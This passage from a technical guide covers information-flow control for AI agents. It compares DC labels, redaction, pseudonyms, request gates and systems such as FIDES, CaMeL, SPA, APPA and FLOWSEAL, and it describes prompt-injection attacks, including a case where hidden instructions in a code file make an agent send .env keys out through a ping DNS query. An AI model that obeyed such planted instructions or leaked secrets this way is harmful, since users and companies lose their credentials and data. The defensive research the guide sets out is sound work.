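Each company on a route can read the prompt on its own, so the route's formula joins the members of its audience with "or". The direct route with the subprocessor has the formula "C or P or S". That formula doesn't imply "C or P", because the reader might be S, so the check blocks prompt 3. In general, an audience's "or" formula implies the prompt's formula exactly when every member of the audience may read every item. DC labels therefore give the same answers as the table of reader sets.

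A request on this route goes to C, P and S, so a developer could easily mislabel the route "C and P and S". That formula implies "C", so the check would let the key out.

The two models differ slightly when reader sets aren't nested. For the two customers' records, the combined formula is (C or P) and (C or S), which simplifies to C or (P and S). This formula lets P and S read the comparison if they act together, whereas the intersection allows only C. The difference doesn't matter on an ordinary route, because P and S can each read the prompt alone. It would matter if the company encrypted the text so that P and S had to combine their keys.

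DC labels also don't separate readers from owners. The LIO documentation on Hackage, the Haskell package archive, defines the secrecy formula as the combinations of principals that may make the data public. If the source code has the formula "C or P or S", a program running with P's privileges could release it to everyone. Myers and Liskov's labels can make C the only owner and P just a reader. Montagu and colleagues show that neither model can fully represent the other when the authority to release data is taken into account, at least without a hierarchy of principals. The company can avoid the problem in its own scaffold by never giving a program P's privileges. Neither system can control what P does with the text on its own machines.

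DC labels cannot express a storage limit, but LIO accepts other label types. The developer has to supply an order, a join (least upper bound), a meet (greatest lower bound), and highest and lowest labels. Reader sets with storage limits meet these requirements. The lowest label lets everyone read the data and store it indefinitely, and the highest allows no readers and zero days of storage.

DC labels can express who may read a prompt, but ELBA, as the paper describes it, doesn't apply them to the provider. A model call takes ordinary strings and returns a value of the type the developer asked for. For example, a calculator agent returns an integer. The agent's type forbids the generated program from reading files or using the network, but ELBA has already sent the prompt to a language model to get that program.

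A developer could close this gap by turning the model call into an output that LIO checks. LIO is well suited to this because a program must remove the label from a protected value before putting it into an ordinary string, and removing it raises the program's current label. If the agent put the access key into a prompt, the current secrecy formula would imply "C", and the call would fail on every hosted route.

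### Why trusting an answer doesn't permit showing a secret

*Language-Based Agent Control* tests its information-flow policies on a different problem, attacks that use untrusted text to control an agent. The experiments used the Slack tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks. Under the policies, when a model reads untrusted data, its privileges fall to those of the data's source. To simulate the worst case, the researchers made the compromised subagents follow the attacker's instructions. For each of the four models, between 114 and 310 of the 735 attacks succeeded without the policies, and none succeeded with them.

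With no attack under way, ELBA completed fewer tasks with the policies (8 to 10 of 21) than without them (14 to 18). CaMeL, the system from the earlier example about retries, completed 4 to 6 with its own policies.

These results concern integrity, meaning who may have influenced data or an action. They don't address confidentiality, since the subagents received the Slack data in their prompts whether or not the attacks succeeded. DC labels have separate formulas for secrecy and integrity. When data from several sources is combined, the new label joins their secrecy formulas with "and", because every source's restrictions still apply, and their integrity formulas with "or", because any of the sources may have influenced the result.

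A company may trust the model at P enough to run its commands on a production server, but that trust in the model's answers doesn't entitle P to read the access key. R is allowed to read the public documentation, but the company shouldn't run a command from R without checking it, because some of the routers that Liu and colleagues tested rewrote tool calls. The local model is allowed to read the key, but its answers are less trustworthy after it has read a stranger's web page.

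GAAP protects only confidentiality. An injected instruction can still change what the agent does, as long as the change discloses nothing the user has forbidden. A settings file with a single "trusted" flag for each model can't represent these cases. It needs one field for the data the model's route may receive and another for the actions its answers may trigger.

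## Removing sensitive data before the call

When a label check blocks a prompt, a company can often change the prompt and carry on with the task. In the running example, the customer record must not go to the subprocessor, and the access key must not go to any hosted model. The company has to remove each item before the first call that would contain it. If the scaffold removes the key only at call 20, the provider has already received 16 copies, in calls 4 to 19.

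Suppose the customer record is a support ticket. Orla O'Neill, who runs a veterinary practice in Ludlow, writes that her invoices won't import, and the cause is the apostrophe in her surname. The table shows what the provider would receive under each of five methods.

| Method | About the ticket | About the key |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the data out | "Invoice import fails" | Nothing |
| Give a reference | "Ticket 4417" | The name `deploy-key` |
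| Use pseudonyms | "PERSON_1 runs a veterinary practice in TOWN_1. Invoice import fails." | `SECRET_1` |
| Summarise with a local model | "Import fails when a surname contains an apostrophe" | "The settings file contains a cloud key" |
| Run the whole step on a local model | A failing test with an invented name | "The deployment succeeded" |

### Leaving the data out

The ticket's owner lists the fields the task needs, and the tool that opens tickets returns only those. The provider still learns what those fields contain and what kind of work the agent is doing. This method fails when nobody can predict what the task needs, as in this case, where leaving out the surname hides the cause of the bug. Leaving out the key rarely hinders the work.

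Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how much sensitive detail can be removed from a prompt while keeping the answer acceptable. Each sensitive phrase could be deleted, made vaguer or kept. They started from the most heavily redacted version and restored detail until a judge model accepted the answer. On 315 real chatbot prompts, GPT-5 gave acceptable answers with 85.7% of the phrases deleted and only 5.7% kept unchanged. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model tested, needed 69.7% kept unchanged.

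A company can't use this search as a filter, because the search sends the original prompt to the hosted model to get an answer to compare the others with. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to choose the redactions directly, the models mostly disclosed more than the search had found necessary. The test excluded prompts consisting mainly of code, so a coding agent may need to leave more unredacted.

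### Giving the model a reference to the secret

With this method, the company stores the key in a program that the agent can't read, and the prompt contains only the key's name. To deploy a service, the model requests an action such as this one.

```
deploy(service="staging", credential="deploy-key")
```

A tool on the company's side looks up the key, calls the cloud service and returns the result without the key. The model provider learns the key's name, what the agent uses it for, when the agent uses it, and the result. If the result contains customer data, it needs its own label check.

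To keep a key out of an agent's prompts, the tool that uses the key has to run separately, with permissions that the agent's own commands lack. An agent that can run commands can print a key stored in an environment variable. Searching the output for the key can miss it, because a command could print the key backwards or in another encoding.

Giving the agent a reference to a key instead of the key itself breaks tasks that depend on the exact value, such as finding a stray space at the end of the key. It also protects the key less well when the program under test needs it, since the agent can change that program to print the key. A reference limits only what the provider can read. The agent can still do damage with the key through the tool, so the tool should permit only the actions the task requires.

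### Replacing names with pseudonyms

A local program finds names and other identifiers, replaces each with a placeholder, and records the pairs in a table. It uses the same placeholder each time an identifier appears, so the model can connect messages about the same person. When the reply arrives, the program puts the originals back. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that keeps the table in memory and discards it after each request.

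An agent has to keep the table of placeholders and real names across calls. If the model outputs a query for PERSON_1's invoices at call 20, the scaffold has to look up the name it replaced at call 3, run the query with that name, and replace the names in the result before sending it to the model. Keeping the table for one session is usually a good compromise, because reusing placeholders across sessions would let the provider connect a customer's tickets over months.

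The provider still learns everything the program didn't replace, including which facts belong to the same person. Pseudonyms break tasks that depend on the replaced text. When PERSON_1 replaces the name, the apostrophe is gone, so the import works and the agent can't reproduce the bug. A placeholder is a useful backup when a secret turns up unexpectedly in a log, but a planned reference to the key is more reliable because nothing has to detect the key first.

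### Using a local model for a summary or a whole step

A local model can read the ticket and write a short description for the hosted one. The provider learns whatever the description contains, and the task may fail if the local model omits or changes an important detail. In one example from *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026), a rewriting model added a pet Chihuahua to a question about a child's heart. In the paper's comparison, 7.2% of rewrites introduced sensitive details that didn't follow from the original.

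A free-text summary can also contain any secret the local model has read. The company can limit this by making the model choose from a fixed list. If the list has eight types of bug, the choice reveals at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the ticket.

Alternatively, the local model can do the whole step. It reads the ticket, finds the cause and writes a test with an invented name, such as O'Example. The provider receives only the test, as long as the scaffold keeps the local model's transcript out of the history it sends. This works well for the ticket because the test keeps the apostrophe without identifying the customer. The method fails when the local model can't do the step well enough, and it may be slower.

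Some systems instead have a local and a hosted model write an answer together, one token (a short piece of text) at a time. *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026) tested this with private context available only to the local model. For one pair of Llama models, accuracy on a medical test rose from 50.1% for the better model alone to 66.4% for the two together. But the hosted side sees the tokens the two models agree on, and these can reveal the private context. A company using such a system should treat every shared token as text it has sent to the provider.

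### A redactor is a declassifier

Each method can release information derived from a protected item under a less restrictive label. This is called declassification, and the item's owner must authorise it. Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, classify the rules for it by what a program releases, who releases it, where in the system, and when.

| Question | Ticket with pseudonyms | Key used by reference |
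|---|---|---|
| What? | The bug report without names, addresses or phone numbers | The key's name and the results of using it |
| Who? | The customer, or the company if its contract allows | The team that runs the cloud account |
| Where? | One redactor, called by the gate that checks outgoing requests | The tool that holds the key |
| When? | While the ticket is open | During an approved deployment |

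A rule that addresses only one of these questions can fail. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may log four digits of a credit card number. If an attacker can choose different digits for each purchase, the log eventually contains the whole number. A tool that tells an agent whether the key begins with a given string has the same weakness. If the key has 40 characters drawn from 64 possible symbols, the agent could work it out in at most 40 × 64 = 2,560 queries.

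The owner should set in advance which fields the redactor lets through. If the model's output determines this instead, an attacker may be able to influence the selection through instructions in a web page or ticket.

A verifier can extend the earlier comparison of two runs to allow for redaction. Let *D*(*x*) be the redacted form of ticket *x*. For any two tickets *a* and *b*, with everything else the same:

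if *D*(*a*) = *D*(*b*), then requests(*a*) = requests(*b*)

If this holds, the provider learns nothing about the ticket beyond its redacted form. But a redactor that changes nothing also satisfies the rule, because *D*(*a*) and *D*(*b*) are then equal only if the tickets are identical. The proof can confirm that nothing bypasses the redactor, but the company still has to trust the redactor to remove the right things. Any name it misses is part of *D*(*x*), so sending that name to the provider doesn't violate the rule.

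Sabelfeld and Sands point out a similar problem with reversible functions. A rule that permits releasing *f*(*h*) also permits releasing *h* if anyone can work out *h* from *f*(*h*). For example, a company might replace phone numbers with hashes, which are fixed-length codes computed from the numbers. There are only 10 billion ten-digit numbers, so a provider that knew the method could hash them all and find the match. Replacing the phone numbers with random placeholders instead avoids this problem.

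The redactor also reads everything it is supposed to protect. If it runs as another company's hosted service, that company belongs in the audience.

### Why a prompt without names can identify a person

The pseudonymised ticket still reveals that PERSON_1 runs a veterinary practice and can't import invoices. Together, such traits can identify someone even if many people share each one. A person is *k*-anonymous if the disclosed traits fit at least *k* people, including that person.

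Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, estimate *k* by starting with a population *N* and multiplying by the share of people who have each trait:

*k* ≈ *N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Each share is calculated among the people who have the earlier traits. Suppose the company has 20,000 customers, of whom 1 in 50 is a veterinary practice. If 1 in 100 of those practices is in Ludlow, and 1 in 20 of the Ludlow practices has trouble importing invoices, the expected number of matches is 20,000 × 1/50 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 0.2. The description therefore probably fits only O'Neill. Hiding the town raises the estimate to 20. The provider knows which company's account sent the prompt, so it could start with that company's customers instead of the whole country.

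Li and colleagues use a language model to estimate the shares and haven't checked the results against real population statistics, so their numbers are better for comparing two versions of a prompt than for promising a customer that she is one of 20 people.

Agents with web search make identification easier. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked six of 24 anonymised interviews with scientists to specific published works, and in some cases identified the interviewee. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a test based on Netflix Prize film ratings, agents recovered 79.2% of identities from very sparse data, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. The agents also identified specific people from redacted conversations with AI systems.

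Scientists are probably easier to find than a vet with an invoicing problem, because they publish papers. These experiments show what a recipient could do, but they are not evidence that any provider does it. They also cast doubt on tests in which the attacker has only the prompt. Zhou and colleagues' attackers recovered at most 7.7% of deleted phrases and 14.9% of phrases that had been made vaguer on any dataset, but they did not search the web. According to *AgentDoxx* (2026), earlier tests of anonymisers based on language models had the same limitation.

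### Pattern scanners and methods for free text

A secret scanner searches for known patterns, such as the fixed prefix of one type of key. It is fast and gives the same result every time. Names, addresses and private circumstances rarely follow a pattern, so removing them from free text requires a model that recognises names or rewrites sentences.

Agyemang and colleagues tested these approaches on 1,300 synthetic prompts with 4,014 marked items. The table shows the share of items that still had at least four consecutive characters in the outgoing text.

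| Prompts | Patterns only | Patterns and name recognition | The same, plus local rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with personal details | 81.2% | 15.3% | 13.9% |
| 300 with secrets in configuration and code | 52.1% | 31.8% | 31.6% |
| 200 that identify someone indirectly | 100% | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| 300 with proprietary code | 90.5% | 58.5% | 55.8% |

Four characters can match by chance, so these figures overstate some leaks. If only items that survived whole are counted, patterns and name recognition together missed 7.0% of personal details and 16.2% of secrets. Among the personal details, no email address or phone number survived whole, but 12.3% of people's names and 25.9% of organisations' names did.

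Agyemang and colleagues report that pattern matching caught every AWS access key but missed every password. Even a known type of credential can be hard to catch completely. An AWS access key ID has a recognisable prefix, but the secret key paired with it looks like any other random string.

A miss rate of 16.2% is too high for credentials. If a .env file has five secrets and a scanner misses each independently at that rate, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.838⁵, or about 59%. Real misses are less independent, because a scanner tends to miss the same types of secret every time. For the same reason, a secret it misses at call 4 will probably go out in all 37 requests.

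The best overall result in this test, 0.6% for personal details, came from adding a local model that answered requests it classified as easy. It handled 472 of the 500 prompts, so most of the protection came from not sending those prompts to the hosted model. Agyemang and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the local answers, but they did test the effect of redaction on 50 prompts containing personal details. A judge model preferred the answer to the original prompt over the answer to the redacted version 78% of the time. The same small model wrote and judged the answers, so this is weak evidence about a leading hosted model.

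*P2Skill* (Ryu, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to protect sensitive data on 600 real chatbot queries with 1,463 marked identifiers. One was Presidio, an open-source redactor, used with and without GLiNER, a model that recognises names. Another was *PAPILLON* (2024), in which a local model rewrites the query, a hosted model answers it, and the local model adapts the answer. The paper's own system, also called P2Skill, splits a query into parts and keeps some of them local. The last column shows how often a judge found the answer at least as good as the hosted model's answer to the original query.

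| Method | Identifiers sent | Quality kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Presidio with GLiNER | 22.8% | 45.2% |
| PAPILLON with Llama 3.2 | 26.3% | 24.2% |
| PAPILLON with Gemma 4 | 78.8% | 87.0% |
| P2Skill with Gemma 4 | 15.6% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 alone, running locally | 0% | 87.7% |

The two PAPILLON rows show how much a rewriting method depends on its local model. With Gemma 4, PAPILLON preserved quality but sent most of the identifiers to the provider. A company would therefore need to repeat the test whenever it changed the local model.

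The small local model alone did better than every method that sent text to the hosted model. However, the hosted model was GPT-4o, which is well behind the current leaders, and Ryu and colleagues used ordinary queries, not ones chosen to exceed the local model's ability. The result is a good reason to try a local model first on simple steps, but it doesn't show that such a model could repair a large codebase.

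Huang and colleagues tested whether a redactor can tell which sensitive details a task needs. A peanut allergy, for example, matters to a request for snack ideas but not to a request for a Python script. They tested on 1,600 of their benchmark's 3,167 prompts. On the general prompts, Presidio left 53.7% of the unnecessary sensitive details in place. On medical exam questions, redacting with Presidio reduced accuracy from 79.5% to 64.2%.

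A rewriter trained to distinguish necessary from unnecessary details left 2.2% of the unnecessary ones in the general prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B preparing the final answers, medical accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 60.7% for the local model alone. But a broader privacy check by GPT-4o-mini flagged 68.4% of the rewrites, most often because a combination of clues might identify someone. A judge model may flag harmless text, but the gap between 2.2% and 68.4% is large enough to make a low count of surviving details poor evidence of anonymity.

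### Attested confidential computing

Attested confidential computing leaves the prompt intact and changes whom the customer has to trust. It runs the model in an enclave, as AEGIS does with a router's code, and the hardware signs a measurement of the code in the enclave for the customer's software to check. The customer then trusts the hardware, the measured code and the check instead of trusting the operator not to look. The check is of little use if nobody has examined the code behind the approved measurement. Agyemang and colleagues warn that the method doesn't protect against a compromised hardware manufacturer or against side channels, such as timing, that reveal data indirectly. They built a checker for Amazon's Nitro Enclaves but didn't run a full model inside one. An owner might accept this method for a ticket that loses its meaning when redacted, but the access key can still be replaced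 with a reference.

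## Enforcing the rule where requests leave

Redaction and references protect a secret only if the scaffold applies them to every request. If the model chose when to apply them, they would be no more reliable than the written rules against opening .env files. A company therefore needs a gate, an ordinary program outside the model that checks each request against the flow rule before it leaves.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) takes the gate's main requirement, complete mediation, from operating systems. A checker must examine every request that crosses a security boundary, and no request can go around it. In one of the paper's cases, Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but mistakenly allowed `ping` without asking. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read API keys from a .env file and send them out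 in the DNS query that `ping` makes. A gate that checked only model calls would have missed this, so the gate should be the only way for the agent's machine to reach the network.

It can be hard to decide where to put a check. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that checks HTTP messages because rules about individual clicks and keystrokes would make little sense. A check at the HTTP layer also catches every hosted model call, but the text has lost its labels by the time it gets there. The scaffold should therefore give the gate a list of labelled items and let the gate assemble the prompt. If only the gate has the provider's API key, a library's direct calls to the provider will fail.

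### What the gate does with each request

```
gate(items, routes):
    (r, t) = combined label of all items
    for route in routes:              # usual route first
        (A, d) = audience and storage time of route
        if A ⊆ r and d ≤ t:
            return send(items, route) with label (r, t)
    if an approved transformation is left to try:
        return gate(transform(items), routes)
    if the owners approve these items for one route:
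        return send(items, that route) with label (r, t)
    refuse
```

Every item in the prompt, including tool descriptions and earlier replies, gets its label at its source. For example, the tool that opens customer records labels the text before any other program handles it.

Commands are harder to label. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a system for agents that keep results between sessions, combines the labels of a tool's inputs with a fixed label for the tool itself, because a tool can return sensitive data even when its inputs are public. For example, the command that listed running processes also printed an Azure key. A shell that can reach the access key must have the fixed label {C}, and the gate would then block every hosted call after the first command. To avoid this, the company should keep the key off the machine where the shell runs.

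Some tools will have no label at first. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls, lets unlabelled results circulate until a check requires their label. If no approved program can supply one, the check fails. This makes it easier to introduce labels gradually, but a gate on model calls needs the label at the next request. The company therefore has to label its common data sources before it turns the gate on.

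The gate finds *A* and *d* by looking up the account, endpoint, model and features this request will use. If a router beyond the gate can choose among several hosts, both values have to cover every host it could choose.

The loop tries other approved routes before it changes the prompt, because rerouting leaves the text intact. A company could reverse the order if it would rather keep using its strongest model and lose some detail from the prompt.

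Asking a person comes late because people who see too many requests stop reading them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. If the user vouches for the email once, the agent can do all ten tasks. Otherwise, the user has to approve each action. Kolluri and colleagues offer this shortcut only for trusting data. They prefer to ask about each call that would release private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation.

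At a model gate, that could mean asking for approval 38 times for one customer record, since it appears in calls 3 to 40. One approval per item, route and session is a reasonable compromise. Once the provider has the record, sending it again on the same route discloses little more, but a new route needs a new approval. The approval has to come from the item's owner, who may not be the user.

The gate should also limit what its refusal messages reveal. If it tells the agent that line 4 of .env contains a working AWS key, the scaffold will add that message to the history and send it with the next request. A fixed message such as "blocked by policy" reveals less. SPA ends the query without giving the planner the reason.

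### The first four calls of the running example

Suppose the usual route has the audience {C, P, S} and keeps a 30-day log, while a second route has the audience {C, P} and stores nothing. The items have the same labels as before.

| Call | What the agent has just read | Label of the whole prompt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public documentation | Everyone, no storage limit | Allow on the usual route |
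| 2 | Private source code | {C, P, S}, 30 days | Allow on the usual route |
| 3 | Customer record | {C, P}, 0 days | Move to the second route |
| 4, with the key in the history | .env file, including the key | {C}, 0 days | Refuse on both hosted routes |
| 4, with the key held by a tool | The name `deploy-key` | {C, P}, 0 days | Allow on the second route |

If the key is in the history, a correct gate would block all 37 remaining hosted calls, although a sensible scaffold would stop or switch to a local model after the first refusal. If a tool holds the key and P may read its name, the gate sends calls 4 to 40 on the same route as call 3, unless it blocks one for another reason, such as a second customer's record.

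If the check refuses call 4, the session can continue, because no model has received the key and no reply can contain it. The scaffold can replace the tool result with the reference and try again. If the first check came at call 20, the replies to calls 4 to 19 might contain the key or something derived from it, and replacing the tool result alone wouldn't be enough. APPA checks a tool's result before it enters the context, which would catch the key before the scaffold built the request.

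### Retries, subagents, summaries and telemetry

Other parts of a scaffold besides the main loop also send text out. A retry or fallback may use a different account or host, so it has to pass through the gate again. The gate should make any change of account or host itself rather than leave it to a later router.

A subagent is a second agent loop that handles part of the task with its own history. In APPA, it starts with a copy of the parent's transcript and the parent's label, because with a fresh label it could send out the parent's secrets as if they weren't sensitive. A subagent that receives only a short task description should also inherit the parent's label, since the parent's model wrote that description after reading everything else. If the subagent reads something more sensitive, the parent's label rises only when the parent accepts a result from it. Discarding the subagent doesn't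 take back any records it already sent to a provider.

The parent can require a fixed form for the result, such as a number or a choice from a list. Kravchenko and colleagues stress that this limits how much information comes back but doesn't make that information public. The deployer has to decide separately to permit a less restrictive label.

A summary of old context needs the combined label of everything it summarises. That label doesn't expire, and it still applies after the original text is deleted. SPA stores each result with its label and restores the label when a later session retrieves the result. If the company wants a hosted model to write the summary, the gate also has to check that request.

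Telemetry can contain whole prompts. If the scaffold sends its traces to a monitoring company M, the gate should treat this as a route with the audience {C, M}. In the running example, M could receive only the documentation. The scaffold could still report token counts and error codes if someone has decided that M may have them.

Some tools call a second model, for example to summarise a web page or judge whether an action is safe. These calls must also go through the gate, even when their purpose is to protect privacy. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FLOWSEAL, which stops personal agents from giving private records to people who ask for them. When the agent writes to an unknown recipient after reading private records, a second model compares the proposed text with the full text of those records. Shim and colleagues reached their models through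 Amazon Bedrock and OpenRouter. A company that did the same would send the full text of its protected records to outside companies whenever it ran this check.

### Why a reply inherits every label in its prompt

Suppose the agent uses call 3 to correct the spelling in the public documentation. The reply probably won't mention the customer, but the model computed it from the whole prompt, including the customer record, and nobody can reliably tell which parts of the prompt affected it. The gate therefore has to label the reply {C, P} with 0 days of storage, and the company can't publish the corrected documentation until someone with the authority to release it does.

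*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) follows the same rule and acknowledges that it may be too conservative. The paper mentions a less strict method that estimates which messages influenced a reply, then regenerates the reply from only those messages. This could give the documentation a less restrictive label, but if a hosted model wrote the first reply from the full history, the provider would already have received the customer record.

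Labels therefore only become stricter as a session goes on. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a label is too strict for a recipient, nothing the agent reads afterwards can fix it. The agent then needs an approval or an authorised transformation. It can avoid this by reading the sensitive item in a separate branch.

Costa and colleagues measured the effect on a basic agent that gives its whole history one label, using GPT-4o and AgentDojo, the benchmark from the earlier ELBA experiments. With no attack under way, turning on the checks reduced the share of banking tasks completed from 98.8% to 37.5%, and of Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%. The completion rate for travel tasks didn't fall, because many travel tools are allowed to run on untrusted data as long as nothing private leaks.

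Most of this loss concerns trust rather than secrecy. For example, the agent could no longer make a bank transfer after it had read untrusted text. A confidentiality gate accumulates labels in the same way, but the loss it causes depends on how often a task mixes data with different permitted readers.

### How FIDES keeps data out of the planner's history

Costa and colleagues built FIDES to avoid some of this loss. Each label lists who may read the data and marks whether the data is trusted. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the history, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows only the variable's name to the planner, the model that chooses the next action. FIDES can label each field separately, so the planner may see the date and amount of a bank transaction while the description stays hidden.

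Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner calls the email tool and gets the names of the variables that hold the emails. It then calls an isolated model with no tools to read the emails and answer only yes or no. If the planner sees a yes, the isolated model puts the date and participants into another variable, and the planner passes this to the calendar tool without reading it.

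FIDES records the type of an answer in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no derived from an untrusted email but reject free text. The version Costa and colleagues tested omitted these restricted answers because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

Before each tool call, ordinary code checks two main rules. A consequential action must come from a trusted context, and everyone who will receive data through a tool must be allowed to read it. Some tools need to satisfy only one. The rules stop data from flowing directly to the wrong recipient, but an observer might still learn something from the order of the tool calls. Preventing that as well would require full noninterference, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive for a practical agent.

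With the checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none had succeeded. AgentDojo sometimes counts an attack as successful even though the policy blocked the tool call.

With the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average, and about 16 points more with o1, a reasoning model. But hiding data makes the work harder. With the checks off, FIDES completed an average of 60.6% of tasks across the four task groups, compared with 84.3% for the basic agent. The paper's introduction gives this loss as 6.3%, but the detailed results show 23.7 points.

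Hidden data can also lead to careless decisions. In one task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent changed it because one amount was large, without looking at the hidden description.

A company could use FIDES's variables to keep the access key from a hosted planner. In these tests, however, FIDES hid only untrusted data, so a confidential record from a trusted source would have gone into the planner's prompt. GPT-4o also served as the isolated model, so hiding an email from the planner didn't hide it from GPT-4o's provider.

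### Planning before the agent reads anything

CaMeL and SPA have the planner write the whole plan before any tool runs, so nothing the agent reads can change it. As Girrens and Wang describe CaMeL, one model turns the user's request into code, and a second, quarantined model reads tool results but can't alter the code. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool's policy checks that record. These policies can be more precise than comparing labels, but the protection depends on someone writing all of them correctly.

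SPA's planner writes plans in a small language with six kinds of step, and a program traces the labels through each plan before the plan runs. If a private value determines whether a step runs, the program makes the step's label at least as strict as the value's. This covers some of the indirect leaks that FIDES allows.

SPA also limits what the planner's provider learns. The provider receives the user's requests and descriptions of stored results, such as "invoice from Acme", but no tool results. The quarantined model still receives the data. This design doesn't suit coding agents well, because they often have to read an error message before they can decide which file to open.

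Planning first provided nearly all the protection in SPA's test. With the labels off, only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded. The labels stopped those four but reduced the share of tasks completed by 24 percentage points, which is a poor trade-off on these figures alone. The test may understate the labels' value, though, because the attacks mainly planted instructions, and labels should help more against planted data such as a false account number.

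### Recovering from a refusal, and checking for leaks

APPA's labels combine reader sets with trust levels. To make refusals less disruptive, APPA lists the approved ways to continue when it blocks a call, such as completing a missing earlier step, getting a single-use approval, applying an approved transformation or moving the sensitive step to a separate branch.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested how much these options help on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent completed 35.0% of tasks without the list and 56.5% without branches, compared with 88.0% for the full system. No attack succeeded against any of the three versions. A model gate should likewise report the available routes and redactions to the scaffold, but the hosted model should receive only the fixed message.

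APPA also checks a call against the label the data will have after the call. In one task, a single tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. A check against the current label would allow this, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. A hosted tool that fetches a private file and passes it to a model poses the same problem for a gate.

FLOWSEAL has only three levels, for the owner's private records, the agent's working memory and outside recipients. It guards against people who disguise requests for private facts as ordinary shared work. The algorithm that Costa and colleagues give for FIDES checks policies in code, as FLOWSEAL does, although Shim and colleagues write that FIDES leaves enforcement to the model. FLOWSEAL's guarantee does not cover mistakes by the model that compares texts.

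The table shows each system's main result. For CaMeL, it uses Kolluri and colleagues' summary of results for this kind of system.

| System | Test | Attacks with the rules on | Tasks completed with the rules off and on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | No real successes by the researchers' count | 60.6% and 50.0% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | None by design, if labels and policies are correct | Up to 30% lower with the rules on |
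| SPA | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 nano | 0 of 949 | 53.0% and 29.0% |
| APPA | Bench-Corp, three models | 0 of 600 | 90.0–92.5% and 88.0–90.0% |
| FLOWSEAL | 105 privacy scenarios, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.5% of private items leaked in one attack, against 28.4% without the tool-call check | 81.2% and 72.4% |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the tasks, models and attacks differ. APPA's small loss was measured on a benchmark that APPA's developers designed around recovery, and the 600 runs repeat the same 20 tasks. Kravchenko and colleagues also ran FIDES on Bench-Corp, where 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded, but they wrote the FIDES policies themselves and left out several rules that the tasks test.

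FLOWSEAL's figures for completed tasks cover requests that needed no private data. When the data's owner was willing to consent, only 32.7% of the requested items reached the recipient under FLOWSEAL, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under prompt-based defences. A company that needs to share records with permission would notice this loss more than the 9-point loss in the table.

### When it is reasonable to trust the planner's model

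None of the five systems, as these papers describe them, checks whether a model's provider may read what the model receives.

| System | Labels | Trusted parties | Text that reaches a model without a reader check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Reader sets, trust and type of value | User, models, system messages and tool descriptions | The history and any variables the isolated model reads |
| CaMeL | Origin and permitted recipients | User, planner's model and tool implementations | Tool results the quarantined model reads |
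| SPA | Secrecy and trust levels set by the deployer | User's requests and the deployer's settings | Requests, descriptions and data for the quarantined model |
| APPA | Reader sets and trust levels | Checking code, tool contracts, approvers and approved transformations | The agent's context |
| FLOWSEAL | Three levels | Agent and tools | The agent's context and the records it compares |

Costa and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers don't directly observe model queries, and they treat those queries as "inconsequential" when checking policies. Girrens and Wang set no policy for the quarantined model's input because that model can't call tools or cause outside effects. That is a good reason not to worry about the model's actions, but its provider still receives the input.

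Kolluri and colleagues, whose agent Prudentia builds on FIDES, say they trust the planner's model, the user and the tools, and they say FIDES and CaMeL do too. This assumption is reasonable for studying attacks that arrive in emails and web pages, where the model's provider isn't the attacker. It is also reasonable for confidentiality if the company runs every model on its own machines, or if everyone on the model's route is allowed to read and store everything the agent can reach. In the second case, the company has to limit the agent's access before the session starts, and check again if the route or its terms change.

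Otherwise, the assumption leaves data unprotected from the provider, its subprocessors and any router. In the running example, FIDES could stop the agent from emailing the customer record to S, but if the planner used the usual route, S could already have received it in a model call. That run would count as secure under AgentDojo's scoring, because no attacker achieved a goal.

Distrusting the model's decisions doesn't limit what it sees. APPA assumes that the model may propose any action, however harmful, but still gives it the whole context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states the stricter principle that a response to an untrusted component must not contain secrets the component isn't authorised to see. When that component is a hosted model, each tool result in its prompt is such a response.

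Most of these systems already have a place for the missing check. A FIDES planner can choose among three actions, one of which is querying the model, and Costa and colleagues note that the system could check policies as soon as the planner chooses an action. The developer would supply the route's audience as the set of recipients, and do the same for the isolated model. SPA could give its quarantined model an input policy like those its tools have, and separately check what the planner receives. APPA could compare a tool result's readers with the model's route before adding the result to the context. A company using FLOWSEAL could run the comparison on a local model, but it would still need a gate in front of the agent's own model.

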